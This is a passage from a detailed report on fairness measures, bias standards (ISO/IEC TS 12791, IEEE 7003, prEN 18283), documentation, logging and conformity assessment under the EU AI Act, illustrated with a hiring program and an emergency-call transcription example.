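Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) proved a version for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. Call those two averages a and b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so in the hiring example:

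- group A: 0.5 = 0.5a + 0.5b
- group B: 0.3 = 0.3a + 0.7b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.2 = 0.2(a − b), so a − b = 1. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so a must be 1 and b must be 0, which means the program predicts perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes that a program cannot satisfy all kinds of fairness at once except in these two cases.

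The theorems concern exact equality, and their practical importance depends on the gap between base rates. If group B had 450 qualified applicants instead of 300, the same program would select 41.5 per cent of the group with a precision of 87 per cent. The selection ratio would be 0.92, and no rate would differ between the groups by more than 4 percentage points. A provider with a tolerance of 5 percentage points could then meet all four measures.

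### Replies to the impossibility results

Some researchers relax the conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires a program's scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates, so no single output has to meet both conditions. In hiring, a score of 0.7 would then mean the same thing in either group, and qualified applicants in both groups would have the same chance of being shortlisted. The shortlist's precision, meaning the share of people on it who are qualified, would still differ between the groups, because Chouldechova's formula applies to any yes-or-no decision.

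Another option is to equalise only one kind of error. In the example, equal opportunity and predictive parity would both hold if the program selected 240 qualified and 30 unqualified people from group B. But an unqualified applicant's chance of being selected would then be 4 per cent in group B and 10 per cent in group A, and the selection ratio would drop from 0.69 to 0.60. The program would also have to perform better on group B than it does now. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) studies this kind of compromise for calibrated scores and finds that it is sometimes impossible. Where it is possible, the method withholds information from randomly chosen predictions for the group on which the model performs better. The paper acknowledges that people may find this hard to accept when the decision concerns them.

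Others dispute that every measure is a requirement of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against requiring equal false positive rates. An employer might give everyone the same test and pass mark, while one group's unqualified applicants mostly fall just short of the standard and the other's fall far short. More of the first group's unqualified applicants will pass by luck, so the false positive rates differ although the standard is the same. That is a fair point about the pass mark, but it doesn't explain why one group's unqualified applicants fall further short, which may be the result of poorer schools.

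*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) equates unfairness with discrimination that is wrong on the face of it, and argues that a lack of calibration is unfair in some cases but not others. On this view, a convincing example from the courts does not settle what is fair in hiring or medicine. This is the most useful reply for standards writers, because it makes the choice of measure depend on facts about each use.

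Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of fairness measures can certify fairness. If two groups' data differ at all, a program can pass every test on the list and still fail another, even when the groups have equal base rates. But the theorem treats any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, and many of those differences, such as how often applicants mention football, would trouble nobody. Passing five tests is therefore not enough to call a system "fair", but the theorem doesn't show that every system is unfair in a way that matters.

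### What a standard can decide

The hiring program would pass a general standard that prescribed equalised odds and fail one that prescribed demographic parity. To choose between the two measures, the standard's drafters would have to decide how far to trust managers' past judgements of who is qualified, and whether employers should make up for disadvantages that arose before anyone applied. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, Corporate Europe Observatory complained in part that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Davis and Schmidt find that the existing documents on bias avoid the contested questions.

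A standard can still make the choice visible by requiring the provider to name a measure, justify it and set a limit before testing. A provider could still pick a measure that its program happens to pass. A simple further requirement would be to publish, for each group, the four counts in the first table of the hiring example, so that anyone could calculate the other measures. A legislator or sector regulator is better placed to prescribe one measure for one use, since it can weigh the interests at stake and be held accountable for the result.

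### The ISO/IEC specification, from start to disposal

The main international text is the technical specification TS 12791. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers systems that sort cases into classes or estimate quantities. It applies to a system's whole life cycle and contains many "shall" clauses.

**Before development.** The organisation must identify stakeholders throughout the project, and these should include anyone whom unwanted bias could foreseeably affect. Organisations that deploy or operate a system must also consider the people it makes decisions about and people whose data was used only to train it. An "at-risk group" can be an overlap of other groups, such as older women with foreign diplomas. The organisation documents the conditions under which it will evaluate the system, including the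 language and culture of its users.

**Buying data and components.** Data suppliers must disclose where the data came from, how they checked its quality and how closely its labellers agreed. They should also disclose where the labelling took place, under what working conditions and, in aggregate, who did it. Suppliers may withhold information because of legal limits, but they must say what they are withholding and why.

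Test data must be representative, and so must training data unless the algorithm is specifically designed to cope with unrepresentative data. For each source, the organisation documents, where appropriate, errors and gaps by group, and the effects of using a label to stand in for something nobody can observe, such as a manager's rating for how well someone works. According to the draft, quantifying unwanted bias is "not usually tractable" at this stage, which is why it asks for so much description.

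**Acceptance criteria.** The organisation must set tolerances for functional correctness before it evaluates the system, and must justify them in writing. The criteria must be testable, and any that concern outputs must be quantitative. For the hiring program, the provider might require that no group's false negative rate (the share of qualified applicants it rejects) exceed 25 per cent. The program would pass, because its rate is 20 per cent in both groups. But ISO and IEC suggest no figure, so a provider could set the limit at 60 per cent if it gave a reason.

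If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also name the stakeholders who took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The draft does not specify what happens if they are dissatisfied.

Static tests examine the data without running the program, for example to see whether one group's records have more missing values. Dynamic tests run the model and then the whole system, on test data separate from the training data, and compare results between groups. Testing the whole system matters because a model with equal error rates can still be used with an application form that confuses people who read the language poorly. Testers must also try extreme inputs for each at-risk group, such as a CV with a 15-year gap, and document why they chose their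 measures.

**Use and disposal.** The organisation must define what will trigger a complete retest, which could include retraining, use in a new country or a change in social norms. When it retires the system, it should keep documents and data, as appropriate, so that people can still investigate past incidents.

An organisation could follow all these steps and release a program with a selection ratio of 0.3, provided it had justified its criteria and disclosed the difference in correctness. The clauses are still useful because an auditor can check whether the criteria were set before the test results came in, and a provider that has to explain a difference to applicants has a reason to look for its cause.

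### Ways to reduce bias

TS 12791 lists techniques that change the data, the training or the outputs. A simple technique that changes the data is to give some examples more weight in training. Kamiran and Calders described a version in 2012 in which each example's weight is the number of examples with the same group and label that one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

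In the hiring data, 800 of 2,000 applicants (40 per cent) are qualified, so each group of 1,000 would have 400 qualified members if the shares were equal. The 300 qualified applicants in group B each get a weight of 400 ÷ 300 = 1.33, and the 500 in group A each get 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. Unqualified applicants get 600 ÷ 700 = 0.86 in group B and 600 ÷ 500 = 1.2 in group A. The weighted data then contain the same share of qualified people in each group, and a model trained on them tends towards demographic parity. If managers undervalued group B, the weights partly correct for it. If the difference in qualifications was real, the new scores will be too high for group B and too low for group A.

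During training, developers can add a penalty for differences between groups or use a second model as an adversary. The adversary is trained to predict each applicant's group from the main model's predictions, and training continues until it can't. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if base rates differ between groups, features with no trace of the group, both overall and among the qualified and the unqualified separately, hold no information about who is qualified. Removing only part of the trace keeps some of the predictive power, and they calculate the best available trade-off between removing the trace and keeping that power.

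After training, the provider can change the threshold for selection. According to the draft, increasing decision thresholds "tends to allow more people" to receive positive outcomes. That is true where a low score is good, as with credit risk, but in the hiring program a higher threshold would exclude more people.

The draft also suggests separate classifiers for different groups. This could easily be illegal in US hiring, because Title VII has banned using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests since 1991. Removing the continuous-service rule from the CV program is legally safer, since the same criteria then apply to everyone.

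### IEEE 7003 and the European draft

IEEE, the engineers' association, published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025. It describes a process and sets no limits on bias. The process centres on a "bias profile", a document in which an organisation records its decisions about bias over the life of a system, including whom the system affects, how well the data represent them and how the organisation will detect drift. The profile could hold much of the evidence needed for TS 12791, but following the IEEE standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

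prEN 18283 is the standard meant for measuring and reducing bias. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), work on it began in November 2024, and the German edition of the draft is dated November 2026.

The outline that Davenport presented in June 2025 follows a similar order to TS 12791. It starts with how bias appears, then covers management and assessment, methods for reducing bias in raw data and labels, and finally methods for reducing the impact of bias that remains.

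The draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their specification, in the context of the AI Act. On a narrow reading, the software company and the supermarket chain decide which differences count, and an applicant's objection matters only if the specification or the law already recognises it. But the reference to the Act should at least bring in the biases in Article 10(2)(f), even if the specification omits them.

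### Sensitive data

To compare groups, a tester has to know who belongs to them. A provider that leaves ethnic origin out of the training data may be unable to discover that the program uses postcodes as a substitute for it. The ISO/IEC draft's solution is to keep such information separate from the training data. For example, a credit program can be trained without gender while testers hold gender in a linked file. The draft requires such a link if a group can be identified from the available data.

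EU data protection law can make bias harder to measure, because it generally prohibits processing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so providers can test for differences between men and women under the ordinary rules.

Guessing ethnic origin from names doesn't avoid the problem, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait are also covered. Wrong guesses can also hide bias. If a method assigns 20 per cent of each group to the other, and its errors are unrelated to who is selected, the measured selection rates in the hiring example become 42.2 and 33.8 per cent. The ratio rises from 0.69 to 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

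Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process special categories "exceptionally", where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council deleted the paragraph and moved its content to a new Article 4a. The main conditions stayed:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse, secures the data and controls access.
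- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The supermarket chain could therefore test the program on its own applicants. The legislators reasoned that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias also arises in systems outside the high-risk list, such as some that assess applications for public permits. They also wanted providers to be able to prepare before the high-risk rules apply. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps it.

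Article 4a does not require these newly included organisations to look for bias. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, using data they may use only as an exception. The conditions also make checking harder. A provider that has deleted its data after a correction must collect them again to see whether the bias has returned, and the ban on access by other parties seems to prevent it from sending the file to an outside laboratory.

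A standard could have helped here, but Davenport's group left Article 10(5) out. He explained that the article gave a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and that the committee had little earlier work or specific knowledge to draw on. In particular, the group did not know how to standardise "strictly necessary" or "cannot be effectively fulfilled". The new article uses the same phrases, so providers still have to judge when ethnic data are indispensable.

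### What is missing for systems that generate text

A chatbot that writes a job advertisement doesn't select anyone, so it has no true positive rate. It can still cause harms that TR 24027 lists, such as stereotyping or demeaning a group. TS 12791 covers the testing of generative systems in one sentence, which recommends public benchmarks, prompts that differ only in a person's group, and very short prompts such as "leader" that leave the model to supply the person's details.

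BBQ, one of the benchmarks it names, is a set of about 58,000 questions by Parrish and colleagues (2022). A typical item describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. When the text doesn't say, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that keeps choosing the grandfather shows a stereotype. The score is easy to reproduce, but a model can learn to answer "unknown" to such questions and still write job advertisements that put off older applicants.

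Paired prompts come closer to real use. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI sent ChatGPT the same requests under different user names and had a language model compare the answers. Less than 1 per cent of the differences between names reflected a harmful stereotype. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested another cue, dialect, by giving models texts with similar content in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, but described Black people favourably when asked about them directly.

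The usual measures still apply when an employer uses a language model to choose applicants, but the results depend heavily on how realistic the test conditions are. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial and open models on CVs. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid bias removed most differences. When they added details such as a company's name and description, or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. TS 12791 lists instructions to avoid bias among its techniques for pre-trained models. Karvonen and Marks kept the gaps below 2.5 points by finding and neutralising the directions in a model's internal activity that track race and gender. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to that activity.

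The models in these studies are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The methods remain usable, but no general standard yet specifies which prompts represent a system's use, how large a difference is acceptable, or who may judge whether an answer is a stereotype. A provider that wants an acceptance criterion could start by collecting real requests to its system, changing only the details that suggest a person's group, and deciding before the test how often the answers may differ in a way that would matter to that person.

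## What evidence must an organisation produce, and for whom?

A provider that has set limits for accuracy and bias must also show others that its system stays within them. The AI Act and the standards call for four kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Example for the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Records of process | Who decided or checked something, and when | A dated memo setting the limit on false negatives |
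| Test results | How the system performed under stated conditions | False negative rates for each group, with intervals |
| Descriptions of the system and its data | What the system is for and what went into it | The years and branches that past applications came from |
| Records from operation | What the system did in use | A log of each ranking and the model version behind it |

An organisation can be strong on one kind of evidence and weak on another. For example, a company may keep complete minutes of meetings about a poor program, or have excellent test results but no record of which version it tested.

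### The technical documentation

Most of the evidence on a high-risk system goes into one file, the technical documentation. The European Commission's edition of *Article 11* requires the provider to draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The file is meant for national authorities and the notified bodies that assess some of these systems. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. The Commission still has to supply this form, and notified bodies must accept it. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

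The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, and they include all four kinds of evidence:

- **Process:** the steps of development, any pre-trained models from other companies, the trade-offs the provider made between requirements, the risk management system and later changes.
- **Tests:** the procedures, data and metrics, an account of why the metrics suit the system, and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons".
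- **Descriptions:** the system's purpose, versions, architecture and optimisation goal, and where relevant "datasheets" on the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data.
- **Operation:** the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The provider also lists the harmonised standards it applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. The signatures are useful because they give an investigator a person to question. But Annex IV specifies only what the file must contain, so the justification of a metric can be two lines or twenty pages long.

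The ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias requires a test plan ("shall") but only recommends a test completion report ("should"). The evaluation framework by Raza and colleagues is stricter, requiring a confidence interval for every score and an evidence package that records the settings that produced it. A benchmark result is void if contamination (test material in the training data) reaches 40 per cent.

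### Instructions for use

Deployers receive a different document, a set of instructions required by the European Commission's *Article 13*. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could change that accuracy, the known risks, the human oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and read the logs.

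The instructions must give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", while Annex IV asks for the same figures without that qualifier. A software company could therefore tell an authority that its hiring program rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than others, and then argue that the supermarket chain doesn't need to know. The wording does not rule out this argument, though it is a poor one because the chain has to obey discrimination law when it uses the program.

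### Logs and monitoring after sale

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice new risks or substantial changes, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article sets minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

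A draft standard, prEN 18229-1, is to supply the detail for other systems. It went out for enquiry in May 2026. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An "event" can also be an expected change that does not occur, such as when no transcript appears for an emergency call.

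The draft also ties how long an organisation must keep logs to the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the organisation must keep them long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause. A melanoma that the skin-cancer program missed might be discovered two years later, whereas the Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months.

Bisconti and Galisai propose that logs be protected against tampering and record inputs, outputs, the system's confidence, the model version and any actions taken through other software. Without the model version, an investigator could not tell whether a later update had already removed the fault.

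Providers must also look for problems themselves. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use. They often depend on deployers for this data. For example, only the supermarket chain knows how well the people it hired have performed. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the first sale. The Commission's template for the plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

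### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Researchers had designed templates for describing data and models before the Act existed. In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, based on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses to avoid and who maintains it.

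In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that list a trained model's intended uses and report its performance by group and by combinations of groups, such as older women. A system card describes the whole product, including the filters, tools and interface around the model. The difference matters because a speech model with excellent results on its model card can be part of a product that cuts off the first two seconds of every call. Bisconti and Galisai describe system cards as concise public summaries, but those from leading AI developers can be more than a hundred pages long.

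ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. It sorts the items by level: the context of use, the system, the model and the datasets. A buyer and a supplier who both use it can be sure they mean the same thing by each item. The standard does not specify how much of this information a particular reader should get, but the Act does for high-risk systems.

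### Who receives what

| Reader | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | Technical documentation and datasets; source code under strict conditions |
| Notified bodies | Technical documentation; datasets where the assessment needs them |
| Deployers | Instructions for use; logs under their control |
| Staff who work with the system | Notice before it enters the workplace; training for those who oversee it |
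| People subject to decisions | Notice that high-risk AI is involved; on request, an explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision |

Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can see the most evidence. But under *Article 74*, they can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

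People subject to decisions receive very little information. Deployers must tell them that high-risk AI is in use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The right to an explanation, in RGPD's *Article 86*, covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right excludes critical infrastructure, so nobody could use it to ask about the chlorine program at the waterworks. AlgoSoc points out that it also applies only where data protection law doesn't already provide one.

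A rejected applicant could therefore learn that the program placed her in the bottom half of the list and that the chain interviewed only the top half. Neither the notice nor the explanation has to include how often the program wrongly rejects people with gaps in their CVs, which she would need to know to judge whether her case was part of a pattern. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that she can complain to a market surveillance authority. She would have to suspect a breach first, though. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court.

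The one way around this is a public EU database in which providers must register most Annex III systems. Each entry includes the instructions for use, except for systems used in policing, migration and border control. An applicant who knows the program's name could look there for error rates by group, but she would find them only if the provider had thought it appropriate to tell deployers.

### The reasons for confidentiality

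artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* obliges authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. Privacy is another reason, since recordings of emergency calls or files of past applicants could expose the people in them. Applicants who knew exactly how a program scores CVs could also write theirs to suit it.

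Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see a principle of proportionality in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, under which more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience. This is a sensible way to treat source code and raw data, but it doesn't justify withholding a system's error rate for a particular group, which would hardly help a competitor copy the system. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that providers can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming secrecy for basic functions of a system.

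In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that under EU data protection law, a company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Article 86 of the AI Act contains no such procedure.

### An assurance case for emergency calls

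A file can contain every document listed in Annex IV, yet the assessor may still have to work out what they prove together. An assurance case, which the Act does not require, is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states what risk remains. Engineers have long written assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants. Bisconti and Galisai recommend them for AI because, for many systems, no explanation of the model's inner workings would count as proof of safety, so the argument has to rest on tests and statistics.

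Suppose a company sells a program that transcribes emergency calls and suggests a priority to the call handler, a use listed in Annex III. The company claims the program works equally well for native and non-native speakers.

**Requirement.** In a similar example from ISO and IEC, the organisation behind a speech recogniser can document that it expects both native and non-native speakers. The company adds that a caller's first language must not make a dangerous mistake noticeably more likely. An assessor could ask who counts as non-native, since the term covers both a tourist and a nurse who has worked in the language for thirty years.

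The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A missing "please" raises the rate as much as a missing "not" in "he is not breathing". The company therefore counts calls with a critical error, meaning the transcript gets the location, the emergency or a negation wrong. The assessor could ask whether the people who judged the transcripts knew which group each caller belonged to.

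No test can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so the company must set a limit on the gap it will accept. Before testing, it decides that the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap must lie below 2 percentage points. The assessor could object that this limit is too generous, because for a service with 50,000 non-native callers a year, a gap of 2 points means 1,000 extra calls with a critical error.

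The company tests the program on 3,000 recorded calls from each group, taken from emergency centres that supplied no training data.

| Callers | Calls | Calls with a critical error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 3,000 | 90 | 3.0% |
| Non-native speakers | 3,000 | 114 | 3.8% |
| Vietnamese speakers (among the non-native) | 150 | 15 | 10.0% |

The gap between native and non-native speakers is 0.8 points, with an interval of −0.1 to 1.7, so the program passes. With the same rates but only 1,000 calls per group, the interval would have been −0.8 to 2.4. The company could then have truthfully reported "no statistically significant difference", even though the data would not have ruled out a gap above its own limit. An assessor should be wary of that phrase whenever the test is small.

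Some doubt remains because the average for non-native speakers doesn't show the result for Vietnamese speakers, whose true error rate is probably between 6 and 16 per cent. A rate this far above the average is unlikely to be luck, even though a search through thirty languages will find one that did badly by chance. The company could improve the program and test it on new calls, or narrow the claim and warn call handlers. It also doesn't know yet whether handlers notice the mistakes. The ISO/IEC specification requires tests with users, where appropriate, because people may rely too much on what is on the screen.

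The case file contains the dated limit, the test plan, the model version, the signed report and the unresolved doubts. Authorities can see all of it. The emergency service may see only the two main rates, and callers see none of it.

**Monitoring trigger.** Each month, staff check 300 randomly chosen calls from non-native speakers. If the error rate is the same as in testing, they should find about 11 critical errors. The company decides in advance that 20 or more will trigger a full retest. With an unchanged error rate, chance would trigger a retest about once in seven years. If the true rate doubled, the monthly check would trigger one in about three of every four months. The assessor could point out that a smaller rise might go unnoticed for a long time, and that the check relies on handlers to recognise non-native speakers. Bisconti and Galisai would also have the company update the case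 whenever it retrains the model or operating conditions change, for example when many people arrive from a new country.

### How complete the documents are in practice

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no body of Annex IV files to study. The best evidence comes from documents that developers publish voluntarily.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each measuring whether the company discloses enough about one topic. They asked 23 companies for reports. For six of the 13 developers, they gathered the information themselves, partly using an AI agent. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

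Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Most companies published many evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorised answers. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

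The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, because the researchers had changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies. But part of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy figures it had given in 2024. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

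The index covers only public information, and a company may keep thorough documentation private. Releasing a model openly doesn't guarantee good documentation either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models with publicly downloadable parameters and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

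Smaller developers often leave limitations and evaluation out of their model cards, though these parts matter most to a cautious reader. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang and colleagues studied cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about one in six covered limitations, and roughly the same share covered evaluation. One likely reason is that Hugging Face's software can fill in training details automatically, while a person has to work out the limitations.

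Popular datasets have more complete documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on the same site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had every recommended section, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. Both studies include many hobby projects, so they are weak evidence of how a maker of medical software would fill in Annex IV when it could be fined, but they could help an assessor decide which sections to read first.

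### What documents alone cannot show

A complete file can still be wrong. A signature on a bias review doesn't show how much time the reviewer spent on it. If nobody recorded calls from people who stammer, the file won't show that the program fails them. The provider also chooses which tests to describe in detail. An outsider who doubts a figure has to repeat the test, which requires access to the system and suitable data.

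Assurance cases have failed in this way before. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although contractors had recently compiled a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40 per cent of the hazards marked "open".

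## Who checks the evidence, and what does a certificate attest?

An outside check helps only if the checker does it properly. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the case without reading the reports. Under the AI Act, providers will assess most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III themselves, with no outside check before the systems reach the market. A company can also pay for a voluntary certificate, but the best-known one for AI covers how the company organises its work, not how well its systems perform.

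### The company, its customer and an independent body

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the organisation.

The software company that sells the hiring program has the best access to it and can rerun every test, but its testers work for managers who want to sell the program. Hiring outsiders doesn't necessarily remove this conflict of interest. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for the AI Act, an audit that outsiders carry out on the company's behalf is still an internal audit. A company that advertises a review by consultants may therefore be describing an internal, or first-party, audit.

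The supermarket chain has its own applicants' files, which the software company lacks, and it can threaten not to renew the contract. But it will mostly look for faults that cost it money. If it gets its ten good candidates by noon, it has little reason to ask how many others the program wrongly rejected.

An independent certification body, such as BSI or DNV, neither sells nor uses the program. Accreditation is meant to check that its auditors are competent. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) takes its definition of accreditation from a regulation of the same year, under which a national accreditation body attests that an assessor meets the standards for a specific task. Each EU country has at most one such body, which must not seek profit. Its staff examine the certification body's procedures and watch its auditors at work. The national accreditation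 bodies also evaluate one another.

Accreditation is for a specific task, so a body accredited to audit hospitals' quality systems is not automatically accredited to audit AI. ISO does not certify anyone itself, and a firm can usually sell certificates for an ISO standard without being accredited. A buyer should therefore check that a certificate names both the certification body and the accreditation body.

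A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under an EU law. States often rely on accreditation when they choose one. European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project Report* (2026) is about this use of accreditation. The AI Act does not require accreditation, so an applicant without an accreditation certificate can submit other evidence of its competence to the national authority.

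### The AI Act's two routes

The first route is internal control, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* describes. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Nobody outside the company has to see the documentation unless an authority asks for it, so the CE marking on the hiring program will attest only to the company's own judgement that the program complies.

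On the second route, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives it considerable powers:

- It gets full access to training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary, remotely if appropriate.
- It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
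- It can examine the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.
- It can enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. If the training data fall short, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

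The route depends on what the system is for, as the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendment set out.

| System | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | Face recognition, once the standards exist | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, without such standards | Face recognition at present | A notified body |
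| Other uses in Annex III | Hiring, exam scoring, credit, emergency calls | The provider |
| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I | The skin-cancer program, as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that takes the second route. A program that sorts emergency patients can fall under a listed use and also be a medical device. In that case, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the procedure for medical devices.

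Under the rule on biometrics, a provider of face recognition needs a notified body today because the standards on accuracy, data and the other requirements are still drafts. Once the Commission has cited them all, the same provider can assess itself, so more standards will mean fewer outside checks on one of the most sensitive uses in the Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed this out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), when the law was still a proposal.

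The Act's recitals justify self-assessment on the grounds that certifiers have experience with product safety but not with risks of this kind. The recitals limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

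Assessment capacity is already a problem because member states have been slow to set up their assessment arrangements. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council let notified bodies for existing product laws assess the AI in those products, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself. The amendment also extended the assessment of these products, which originally covered only the requirements for the system, to include the provider's quality management system.

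### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

To certify a product, an assessor checks it against requirements for that product, usually by testing samples. To certify a management system, an auditor examines whether an organisation has the policies, roles and procedures that a standard requires, and whether its staff follow them. Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065, and management system certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company with a certified management system may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms. The software company could show the mark on its letterhead, but not on the hiring program's start screen.

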